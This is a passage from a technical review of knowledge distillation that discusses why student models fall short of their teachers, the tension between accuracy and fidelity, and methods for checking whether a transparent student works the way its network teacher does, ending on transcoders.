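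The only change that produced a near-perfect copy was starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but at 37.5% the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made almost no difference. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for random weights.

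A perfect copy therefore existed, but training could reach it only from nearby, not from an ordinary starting point. Stanton and colleagues concluded that optimisation was a key reason for low fidelity. Starting nearby is not a usable remedy, because it requires knowing the solution in advance, and a decision tree cannot start from a network's weights because it has no weights of its own.

### What later work adds

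Newer experiments confirm that training can fail to produce an exact copy of the teacher even when the student could be one, and show that the risk depends on the teacher. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports how often students became exact copies of teachers of the same size, which had one layer of 2 to 16 neurons. Students did so most often when the teacher's neurons responded to very different directions in the input, and least often when the neurons were similar.

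The failures took two forms. In some students, a neuron's threshold drifted beyond all the data, so the neuron no longer distinguished between inputs as it should. In others, every threshold stayed within the data but the neurons settled into a wrong arrangement, such as two of them copying the same teacher neuron. Adam did not help either. Raising the learning rate of the output weights and lowering that of the thresholds did help, because it let each neuron reach the right sign before its threshold drifted away. Anyone training a student by gradient descent should therefore try different learning rates for different parts of the student, as well as different optimisers.

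Other results suggest that Stanton and colleagues may have understated the role of the labels. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, students had the same architecture and starting weights as their teacher. When the teacher had fitted 99.98% of its training images correctly, the student disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for a control network trained on the true labels. When the teacher was trained on randomly altered images and fitted only 84% of them, disagreement was 13.6% for the student and 19.6% for the control. The first teacher had nearly memorised its training images, so its labels for them, like those of the Higgs forest, added little to the true ones. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the problem is in the transfer set. But better labels did not solve the whole problem, since the second student still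 disagreed with its teacher on more than one test image in eight.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) also found that fidelity in self-distillation never reached 100%, whatever share of the training data the student received. In contrast to earlier findings, when data were scarce, the students that gained most in fidelity also tended to gain most in accuracy.

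Evidence on size is weaker. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled ResNets on an easier image task with ten classes. Agreement with the teacher was between 95.3% and 95.5% both for students with 11.2 million parameters and for students with 21.3 million. This fits the view that size did not limit the students, but all the models were about 95% accurate, and Yaşar gives no agreement figure for students trained without a teacher. Redesigning the networks' first layers to suit small images raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.2 points, while distillation raised it by at most 0.21.

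Changing the loss can also help. In *Learning to Reason*, Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026) distilled networks that classify time series, such as sensor readings. They replaced a stretch of each series with the corresponding stretch from a series of another class and measured how far the teacher's prediction moved. They then trained the student to show similar shifts. This raised held-out agreement without making the student larger, so the student's form had not been the only limit on agreement. But the altered series are also extra queries to the teacher, so the gain may come as much from a better transfer set as from better training.

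### Trees and formulas

Stanton and colleagues could rule out the student's form as the reason it fell short, because their students had the same architecture as the teacher. A transparent student almost never does, and its form is usually the first thing that limits how closely it can match the teacher, as when a small decision tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary.

When the student is a tree, a useful first experiment is to remove the size limit. A large enough tree can match nearly any transfer set exactly if the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input. Low fidelity on the transfer set therefore comes from the size limit or from a search that uses the permitted leaves badly. The unlimited tree is too large to read, but its fidelity on held-out inputs indicates how much more leaves could improve the student without new queries to the teacher.

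When the student is an ordinary decision tree, training can fail because greedy search can miss the best tree, however many queries it has. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy trees with the best possible trees on 109 real datasets and on artificial ones. At a fixed depth, greedy search failed to find the best tree even as the amount of data grew. Without a depth limit, greedy trees became at least as accurate as the best trees but remained larger. The paper also describes a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg tried to recover known trees from data, and greedy search produced trees about twice as deep as the true ones.

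These comparisons used true labels, but Vidal and Ferry point out that the same solvers could run on a teacher's outputs. The solver would then maximise agreement with the teacher directly, whereas a greedy program has to use a substitute such as Gini impurity. Recent solvers can handle hundreds of thousands of examples, at least for shallow trees, so a builder can often measure exactly how much agreement is lost by using greedy search.

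Another option is to improve a greedy tree after building it. The method in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* turns the tree into an equivalent network, then adjusts all its splits together by gradient descent. The resulting student matches the teacher more closely around a given input than an ordinary tree does. But the method also makes the splits gradual, so we can't tell from the gain whether the original tree was limited by its greedy search or by its abrupt splits.

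Training is rarely the reason a weighted formula with a fixed set of features falls short of its teacher. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied such formulas with teachers of the same type that had more features. They proved that training on the teacher's outputs leads to the same solution as training on the true labels, only faster, because the teacher's outputs remove the random noise in the labels. If such a formula still fits its transfer set badly after long training, its form is probably the cause. Choosing which few of many features to keep, however, can still be a hard search problem.

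To see what a student formula is missing, the builder can fit a flexible model, such as a forest, to the differences between the teacher's outputs and the student's. If the forest predicts these differences on held-out inputs, the formula has left out a real pattern. The features the forest uses most show where to add a curve or a product of two features.

The findings about networks apply most directly to soft decision trees and logic circuits, which also train by gradient descent. Soft-tree nodes that send nearly every input down one branch resemble neurons whose thresholds have moved outside the range of the data. If runs from several random starts end at very different losses on the same transfer set, training failed in at least the worse runs.

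### From symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity on the transfer set, much lower on held-out inputs | Too few queries, or queries in the wrong places | Add queries where real inputs occur; if that is impossible, use a smaller student |
| Low on both, but a better search at the same size raises both | Search | Keep the better search: a solver for trees, new starts and learning rates for soft trees and circuits |
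| Low on both, and only a larger student helps | Form is too small | Allow more leaves or terms, or accept the lower fidelity |
| Low on both, and neither size nor search helps much | Wrong kind of form | Add products, ratios or weighted sums of features, or switch to another kind of student |
| High on both, but predictions are often wrong | Teacher | Improve the teacher, or add true labels to the loss |

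A student often falls short for several reasons at once. Suppose a hospital wants a 16-leaf tree that copies the pneumonia network, and the network's owner charges for each query. The builder starts with 2,000 patient records and sets aside 10,000 others for scoring, enough to make the held-out figures accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The table shows invented values for agreement with the network.

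| Leaves | Queries | Search | Transfer set | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | Greedy | 90% | 84% |
| 64 | 2,000 | Greedy | 96% | 85% |
| 16 | 50,000 | Greedy | 88% | 87.5% |
| 64 | 50,000 | Greedy | 94% | 93% |
| 16 | 50,000 | Best possible tree | 90% | 89.5% |

In the first row, the 6-point gap between the scores on the transfer set and on held-out patients suggests a problem with the transfer set, while the 10% disagreement on the transfer set itself suggests a problem with form or search. Enlarging the tree adds 6 points on the transfer set but only 1 on held-out patients, so most of the new leaves fit chance patterns in the 2,000 records. A builder who stopped there might conclude that larger trees don't help.

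With 50,000 queries, the small tree's two scores are nearly equal, so buying more queries would waste money. Enlarging the tree now adds 5.5 points on held-out patients. The earlier test of size failed only because there were too few queries to place the extra splits well, so the test is worth repeating after any change to the transfer set.

The solver then finds the best 16-leaf tree for the same 50,000 queries, which raises agreement on held-out patients by 2 points. More queries had already recovered 3.5 points of the original 16-point shortfall, so 10.5 remain. Nearly all of that comes from the student's form, because even the best 16-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 10% of the transfer set. The hospital can accept 89.5% agreement, or read a tree with four times as many leaves for 93% and perhaps a little more with the solver. Before the hospital decides, the builder could fit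 a forest to the remaining disagreements to check whether a single new feature, such as the ratio of two blood values, could replace many leaves.

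## Choosing between accuracy and fidelity

A hospital that replaces a 16-leaf tree with a 64-leaf tree may raise agreement with its network from 89.5% to 93%, but the larger tree may not predict deaths any better. If the network is wrong about a group of patients, a tree that copies it more closely will be wrong about them too. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors the network makes.

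### When the goals conflict

For numerical predictions, a single equation connects accuracy and fidelity. Let *y* be the true outcome, *f* the teacher's prediction and *g* the student's. The student's error, *y* − *g*, equals (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *g*). Squaring this and averaging over all inputs (written E) gives

E(*y* − *g*)² = E(*y* − *f*)² + E(*f* − *g*)² + 2E[(*y* − *f*)(*f* − *g*)]

The first term on the right is the teacher's error, which the student cannot change. The second is the student's infidelity. The third is negative if the student's departures from the teacher tend to be toward the truth, and positive if they tend to be away from it.

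Suppose a network predicts a 30% risk of death for a group of patients of whom 20% die. A student that predicts 25% and one that predicts 35% are equally faithful, because each has a squared difference of 0.0025 from the network. The third term is −0.01 for the first student and +0.01 for the second, so the first student's error is 0.0075 below the network's and the second's is 0.0125 above it.

The third term is zero if the teacher predicts the true conditional mean, which here means that the risk it predicts for each kind of patient equals the share who die. Among patients with identical records, *y* − *f* then averages zero and *f* − *g* is constant, so their product also averages zero. The student's error therefore equals the teacher's error plus the infidelity, as in the earlier calculation with the Brier loss, so the most faithful student is also the most accurate.

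No real teacher is that good, but for some students a weaker condition is enough to make accuracy and fidelity agree. If we fit one linear formula to the outcomes, *y*, and another to the teacher's outputs, *f*, the difference between them is the formula we would get by fitting the teacher's errors, *y* − *f*. So if no linear formula can predict those errors, the most accurate linear student is also the most faithful, even if the teacher makes large errors of other kinds. A builder can test this by fitting a model of the student's form to the teacher's errors and scoring it on held-out data. If it predicts nothing, there is little conflict between accuracy and fidelity.

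For classifiers, agreement limits how far the two accuracies can differ:

|accuracy of *g* − accuracy of *f*| ≤ 1 − agreement

When the student and teacher choose the same class, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of cases where they disagree. If a network is right on 90% of patients and a tree agrees with it on 95%, the tree's accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. Similarly, the logic circuit that beat its teacher by 2.8 points on heart-disease data must have disagreed with it on at least 2.8% of patients, with each class weighted equally.

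R² gives a much looser guarantee. Suppose a teacher has an R² of 0.87 on the outcomes, and its predictions have 87% of the outcomes' variance. If a student has an R² of 0.92 against the teacher's predictions, its R² on the outcomes could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99.

### A faithful student that predicts badly

*Faithful to What?* reports a linear student that matched its network closely but predicted medical insurance costs less accurately than a linear formula fitted directly to those costs. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and the directly fitted formula had 0.78. The student had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs.

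According to the paper, the network's advantage comes from patterns that a linear student cannot capture. This explains why the student is worse than the network, but not why it is worse than the baseline, which is also linear. If the student had lost only the nonlinear patterns, it would have had the same formula as the baseline and scored 0.78.

The rest of the loss must come from linear errors in the network, which the student copied. The student's squared error is 0.33 of the variance in costs, the baseline's is 0.22 and the network's is 0.13. Because the baseline is the best linear formula, the student's extra error of 0.11 equals the average squared difference between the two formulas. The difference itself is also the best linear prediction of the network's errors, so adding it to the network's output would cut the network's error from 0.13 to 0.02 and raise its R² to 0.98. That seems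 implausible, both because training should have found such an easy improvement and because medical costs are hard to predict that well.

The four figures can also all hold on the same data only if the variance of the network's predictions is about a third larger than that of the costs. The two variances could be equal once rounding is allowed for, but even that would be strange, because good predictions vary less than outcomes. Either the network exaggerated the differences between customers, or the comparison contains an error, such as a change of scale between steps. These calculations are exact only when the formulas are fitted and scored on the same data, so a small test set could also explain part of the discrepancy.

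Even the 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. If the network had predicted the true average cost for each kind of customer, the direct baseline would have had an R² of about 0.90 against the network's outputs without being trained on them.

In its second test, the paper trained a network and a linear student on housing data from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors are root-mean-square, measured against the true values.

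| Incomes | Network's error | Student's error | Student's R² to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.519 | 0.718 | about 0.65 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.289 |
| Highest 10% | 0.927 | 0.841 | about 0.65 |

The student's fidelity was about the same at middle and high incomes, so it did not show that the student was much less accurate than the network at middle incomes but more accurate at high ones. At high incomes, the third term of the equation must be negative, which means the student departed from the network in the direction of the truth. The network's training data included no such incomes, and the student's straight line happened to extrapolate less badly.

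### Three studies that seem to disagree

Recent studies of distillation between neural networks reach different conclusions about whether following the teacher helps, largely because they make different comparisons.

Lanzillotta and colleagues compared pairs of students that had the same architecture as the teacher. Both students in a pair trained on the same subset of the teacher's training data, but one learned from the teacher's outputs and the other from the true labels. The table shows the results on images in 100 classes.

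| Share of data given to the students | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from distillation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 |

The students that gained most in fidelity also tended to gain most in accuracy. With little data, a student trained on true labels is much less accurate than the teacher, so matching the teacher more closely usually makes the student more accurate.

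The advantage can disappear when the student has plenty of labelled data and the teacher is weak. In another of their tests, the teachers were pretrained networks with only the last layer retrained for the task. With 1,020 flower photographs, the teacher was 86.6% accurate, and distillation raised the student's accuracy from 35.8% to 41.4%. With 75,750 food photographs, the teacher was only 70.8% accurate, and distillation lowered the student's accuracy from the 81.8% it reached with true labels to 75.1%.

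Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that higher fidelity did not reliably go with higher accuracy in language models. Distillation helped their smallest students most, raising average maths scores by about 10% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.2% for one with 7 billion. But the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was between −0.63 and −0.09 on six maths tasks, and between −0.32 and 0.21 on eight commonsense tasks. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Overlap between the student's and teacher's written reasoning predicted performance just as poorly.

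These students did depend on their teachers. When the researchers added heavy random noise to a teacher's logits, one student's maths score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. These results probably differ from the image ones because the two studies compared students differently. Ramesh and colleagues correlated raw agreement with performance across students of different sizes, and size strongly affected how much a student gained. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how much each student's agreement rose above that of an otherwise identical student. A link between agreement and performance within such pairs can disappear when different kinds of students are pooled.

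The clearest evidence that students copy their teachers' mistakes comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small networks to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. They distilled each of six teachers into each of five students. All 30 distilled students beat the same student trained without a teacher, but they also repeated more of their teacher's false positives (other jets mistaken for top-quark jets). When two teachers disagreed about one of these other jets, a student was more likely to label it a top-quark jet if its own teacher did.

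The table shows the false positives of one student, a small transformer, with the weakest and the strongest teacher. Each model's threshold accepts half of the real top-quark jets.

| Teacher | Jets | Without a teacher | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Teacher correctly rejects | 185 | 87 |
| Weakest | Teacher wrongly accepts | 329 | 372 |
| Strongest | Teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
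| Strongest | Teacher wrongly accepts | 211 | 235 |

Copying the weakest teacher removed 98 of the student's mistakes and added 43, while copying the strongest removed 203 and added 24. A student can therefore inherit mistakes and still become more accurate, as long as the teacher corrects more errors than it passes on. A builder can count both on validation data, and should do so separately for each important group, since the balance may differ. Among the top-quark jets for which the strongest teacher's predictions were least certain, the student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation shifted the student's predictions towards the teacher's mistakes.

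All these students were neural networks, and a transparent student may be too simple to benefit. A transformer with about 1,000 parameters did not match its teacher any better and did not benefit, although a network of another design with about 1,800 parameters did.

### Zhou's dilemma

Researchers who extracted rules from networks in the 1990s already faced this conflict. They usually judged the rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (whether rules from different training sessions give the same answers) and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) described an algorithm that could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings, and the four criteria gave no way to choose between the two.

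Zhou argues that the two goals conflict when the network gets an input wrong. With the rules' other answers held fixed, copying the network on that input lowers their accuracy, and giving the right answer lowers their fidelity. Rules that are more accurate than their network must therefore lose accuracy to reach 100% fidelity. Stanton and colleagues' image networks similarly lost their advantage over the teacher as they copied it more closely.

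The argument applies only to inputs that the teacher gets wrong. In an earlier example, a network misdiagnosed 100 of 1,000 patients and its student misdiagnosed 120, including 60 of the same patients. The student's other 60 errors were on patients the network diagnosed correctly, so correcting them would improve both accuracy and fidelity. The two goals conflict only on the 100 patients the network misdiagnosed. A poor student of a good teacher can therefore improve a lot on both.

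Zhou proposes deciding whether the rules are meant to replace the network or to describe it. He calls the first task "rule extraction *using* neural networks", where fidelity should not count, and the second "rule extraction *for* neural networks", where accuracy should not count.

In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) agrees that there is no coherent halfway point, and shows that the choice matters even more for models that control something. In one experiment, decision trees copied car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9% of test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. When a student controls something, a small departure from the teacher can lead it into situations the teacher never meets, where it makes further errors. Measured fidelity therefore also depends on whether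 the builder tests the student in the situations the teacher reaches or in those the student reaches.

Zhou and Bewley are right that a builder should not simply average accuracy and fidelity, but it can make sense to maximise one and set a minimum for the other. A hospital that replaces its network with a decision tree may want the most accurate tree that changes no more than 5% of current decisions, because staff have organised their work around them. Someone who uses a student to discover a pattern in the world needs both accuracy and fidelity to be high.

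### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, argues that people should usually not explain a black box with a readable copy when the stakes are high. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because nobody would need the original if the copy matched it completely. A copy that matches the original on 90% of cases is wrong about it on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust either model.

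Rudin also disputes that readable models predict worse, which is the usual reason for keeping the black box. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. In her work on New York's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data and improve accuracy much more. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

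A more recent interview with Rudin, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), offers a reason for this. It discusses proofs that simple models can perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin calls this group of good models the Rashomon set.

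This supports training a direct baseline when the purpose is to replace the network. But the baseline cannot describe the network, because two models from the same Rashomon set can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for many people. An auditor who wants to know how a bank's network treats applicants learns little from a different model that predicts defaults equally well. The bank can replace its network with a readable model, as Rudin recommends, but the auditor cannot.

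Several philosophers have replied that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares explanation models to idealised models in science, which deliberately misrepresent things but still help people understand them. On this view, a student needs neither perfect fidelity nor the same internal algorithm as its teacher. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also notes that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. The paper nonetheless distinguishes legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

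The comparison works only if the reader knows what the student leaves out. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the simplified model works for a falling stone but not for a feather. A doctor reading a tree that ignores asthma doesn't know when the omission matters unless the builder has measured and reported the tree's fidelity for asthmatic patients. Rudin's 10% is most dangerous when nobody knows which cases it covers. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly recommends setting limits on post-hoc explanations and testing them instead of abandoning them.

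*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites mixed evidence on whether explanations help users. In one study, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the image regions that influenced its output. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Other studies found that explanations increased over-reliance on the system or made human–AI teams perform worse. The radiology study used highlighted images rather than a student model, so whether a small tree would help doctors in the same way needs to be tested separately.

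Rudin proposes two regulations. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Anyone who distils a network can follow the weaker proposal voluntarily by publishing the direct baseline.

### A procedure for choosing

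1. **Fix the purpose before looking at any scores.** Write down which score to maximise, the minimum acceptable value of the other, and the largest student that the intended readers can follow.
2. **Train the direct baseline.** Give it the same form, size and tuning effort as the student, and measure its agreement with the teacher as well as its accuracy. If the teacher is no more accurate than the baseline, distillation for replacement probably has little to offer.
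3. **Look for errors the student would copy.** Fit a model of the student's form to the teacher's errors. If it predicts them on held-out data, correct the teacher when the student is meant to replace it. When the student is meant to describe the teacher, leave the errors in.
4. **Train students over a range of sizes and values of *α*,** the teacher's weight in the loss. At *α* = 0 the student is the direct baseline, and at *α* = 1 it learns only from the teacher. For a tree, *α* can set the mixture of soft and true labels. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
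5. **Plot accuracy against fidelity on validation data,** with one point for each student. Discard any student if another of the same size or smaller is better on both scores, then choose among the rest according to the purpose. Use the test data only once, for the chosen student and its baseline.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pneumonia network is right on 90% of patients. The builder trains six trees on 50,000 patients whose outcomes are known and scores the trees on 10,000 others.

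| Leaves | *α* | Accuracy | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| 64 | 0 | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 64 | 1 | 88.5% | 93.0% |

Moving from *α* = 0 to 0.5 improves both scores at either size, because the network corrects more errors in the tree than it adds. The goals conflict only between 0.5 and 1, where agreement rises by 0.5 to 1 point and accuracy falls by 0.5. Half a point is close to the margin of error with 10,000 patients, so the conflict is small here. Tree size matters more, since with *α* = 1 the larger tree gains 1.5 points of accuracy and 3.5 points of agreement.

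To replace the network, the hospital should choose a tree trained with *α* = 0.5, with 64 leaves if its doctors can read a tree that large and 16 if they can't. To describe the network, it should use *α* = 1, because the true labels can only make the tree match the network less closely. If the 64-leaf baseline had also reached 89%, the hospital could have replaced the network without distilling it, but it would still have needed the *α* = 1 tree to find out what the network had been doing.

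## Checking whether the student works the way the teacher does

A decision tree can give the same answers as a network while using different features. Suppose the pneumonia records contain two blood markers of kidney function, urea and creatinine, that always rise and fall together. The network raises its risk estimate when urea is high and ignores creatinine, while the tree relies on creatinine and ignores urea. The two models give the same answer for every patient in the records, so comparing their outputs on those patients cannot reveal the difference.

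A student can closely match its teacher while using a different feature, even if the two features are not perfectly correlated. If the features have the same mean and variance and a correlation of *ρ*, and the teacher outputs one while the student outputs the other, the student's R² to the teacher is 2*ρ* − 1. The two temperature features in the bike-rental data have a correlation of 0.988, so a student that used one where its teacher used the other could reach an R² of 0.976.

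To tell whether each model uses urea or creatinine, the builder needs inputs in which the two don't rise and fall together. Some real patients' records are like this, because a bleeding stomach ulcer raises urea much more than creatinine. The builder can also edit a patient's record and query both models again, which might give results like these invented ones.

| Change to the record | Change in the network's log-odds | Change in the tree's log-odds |
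|---|---|---|
| Raise urea only | +1.2 | 0 |
| Raise creatinine only | 0 | +1.2 |
| Raise both | +1.2 | +1.2 |

A doctor who read this tree would expect the network to make mistakes if the creatinine test became unreliable, but the real danger is a faulty urea test. Tree-growing programs can easily substitute one test for the other when the two give almost equally good splits.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found the same problem in a small language model that completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model 100 separate times, each time looking for a small circuit that could still do this task, using only sentences with one man and one woman. In those sentences, a circuit can get the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing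 the opposite of the second's. Of the 100 circuits, 77 reached the target performance. On sentences with two men or two women, many of the 77 gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average. Those circuits had evidently used the second name, and the full model can't have relied on that alone.

### Comparing attributions

An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. These scores are exact for a sum of curves but have to be estimated for a network. If the student's and teacher's scores correlate well over many inputs, the two models probably respond to the same features. Three studies from 2026 compare attributions after distillation, though nearly all their students are small neural networks rather than transparent models.

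In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) distilled image networks for narrow tasks, such as telling wading birds apart. Their method, SubDistill, trains the student to match the teacher's outputs and the part of its internal activations that matters for the task. To compare the student with the teacher, they made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a class backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' heatmap scores for patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

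Students trained with SubDistill matched the teacher's heatmaps much better than students trained on outputs alone, and also better than students trained with VKD, another method that matches activations. In some bird images, only the SubDistill student still relied on the head and beak. Its accuracy was 93.6%, against 91.9% for VKD, so accuracy barely reflected how much the heatmaps differed. SubDistill's lead in heatmap similarity grew when the students had only 25% of the data. However, Chormai and colleagues averaged the displayed heatmaps over three training runs, which smooths out differences between runs, so a single student's heatmaps may look less like the teacher's.

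Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues trained students to respond as the teacher does when part of a time series changes, then compared the two models' attribution scores for each time step. The teacher had 812,008 parameters and the student 1,480. They used four attribution methods on seven datasets and measured the mean squared difference between the scores, not their correlation. The difference was smaller than after ordinary distillation in 27 of 28 comparisons. With occlusion, which hides part of the input and records how the output changes, it was 39% to 74% smaller. Occlusion closely resembles the way these students were trained, so the improvements on the other three methods, which use gradients, are better evidence.

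The four methods give widely different estimates of the improvement. For the same students on a dataset of shapes, the difference fell by a factor of 1.7 when measured with occlusion and by a factor of 142 when measured with integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one. A blank map could serve as a baseline for judging whether the remaining difference is small.

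Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled each of three image networks into each of four smaller ones, giving 12 combinations of teacher and student architecture. They compared each model's heatmaps with human-drawn outlines of the objects, not with the teacher's heatmaps. This shows whether a model relies on the object, but if the teacher relies on the background, a faithful student should too.

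In one of Czufarow and Babin's pairs, the share of a small transformer's fine-grained relevance that fell on the object dropped from 6.9% to 3.2% after distillation from a large vision transformer. They list this as a loss of 54%. But the teacher's share was also 3.2%, and the student came within 0.1 percentage points of the teacher on all four of their heatmap scores. The student had therefore become a better copy of the teacher, at least on average, though their heatmaps could still differ on individual images.

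The study also shows how unstable such scores are. An undistilled ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 73.31% has a coarse heatmap score of 6.3% in one of the paper's comparisons and 9.2% in another. One distilled version scored 8.3% in the first comparison, a 32% gain, and another scored 8.2% in the second, a 10% loss.

Some errors come from the attribution methods. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. When a network gives a probability of 0.999, a small change in log-odds moves the probability only 0.4% as much as it would at a probability of 0.5, so a decisive feature can look irrelevant. Measuring the response in log-odds avoids this saturation at the output, but neurons inside the network can saturate in the same way.

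A transparent student lets the builder estimate the size of these errors. The builder can run the attribution method on both the student and the teacher, then compare its scores for the student with the contributions calculated directly from the student's formula. If the scores are wrong for a simple formula, there is little reason to trust the method's scores for the network.

Even perfect attributions would not show how a model combines its features. One model might add the effects of age and urea while another multiplies them, yet in each model the two features could have equal attributions for the same patient.

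### Changing something in both models

A more direct check is to make the same change in both models and compare what happens. Let Δ*t*ᵢ be the change in the teacher's output when the builder edits input *i*, and Δ*s*ᵢ the change in the student's. A skill score for how well the effects match, with a model that ignores the edit as its reference, is

1 − Σᵢ (Δ*s*ᵢ − Δ*t*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (Δ*t*ᵢ)²

In the kidney example, the tree scores 0 when the builder raises urea alone and 1 when the builder raises both markers. When the builder raises only creatinine, the network's output doesn't change, so the denominator is zero and the builder should instead report the average size of the change in the tree's output.

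The direction of each effect matters as well as its size. Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues measure an edit's effect by the KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after it, then divide by the model's average effect for that input. This works as a training signal, but the divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show direction. If an edit made the teacher more confident of a class and the student less confident of it, the two could still get the same score. Dividing by the average also hides the difference when a student reacts half as strongly as its teacher to every edit.

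The new value has to be realistic, for the same reason as in a transfer set. Hewa Dehigahawattage's group took their new values from real series of another class. For patient records, the builder can take the value from another patient who is similar in most other ways.

A matching effect shows that the feature itself changes both models' outputs, which a correlation in the data can't show. It doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose urea really changed, and it covers only the edits that the builder tried. A student can match the teacher on every single-feature edit and still miss an interaction, and the 46 features of the pneumonia data make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three to check. The most informative edits separate features that normally move together, but they also create inputs unlike the training data, on which even a close copy may stop matching the teacher.

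Changing an internal part is harder because the builder first has to know which parts of the tree and the network correspond. The builder can easily force a tree to answer yes to "urea above 30". In a network, the builder would have to find a pattern of activations that represents the same condition, for example with the linear probes that Boix-Adserà used, and then shift the activations along that pattern. If the network's output changes as the tree's does, that is good evidence that both use the condition. If the network's output doesn't change, the network may not use the condition, or the probe may have found the wrong pattern.

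No standard score exists for how closely a student works the way its teacher does. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) want to distil large models of brain recordings into models that scientists can reason about. They say it is still an open challenge to define fidelity criteria that cover causal relationships and modular structure as well as output accuracy.

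### Transcoders and the replacement model

Researchers have built students that copy a language model part by part, which makes it easier to compare the insides of student and teacher. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most are transformers, whose layers contain attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

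A transcoder is a student of one MLP. It takes the MLP's input *x* and tries to reproduce its output *y* with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

*a* = *σ*(*W*ₑₙ *x*)  and  *ŷ* = *W*ₒᵤₜ *a*

The matrix *W*ₑₙ computes how strongly each feature responds, *σ* sets weak responses to zero, and *W*ₒᵤₜ turns the rest into an output. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and *y*, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

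In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. They replaced all the MLPs in a language model with these features, left attention unchanged, and called the result the replacement model. Their largest one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token.

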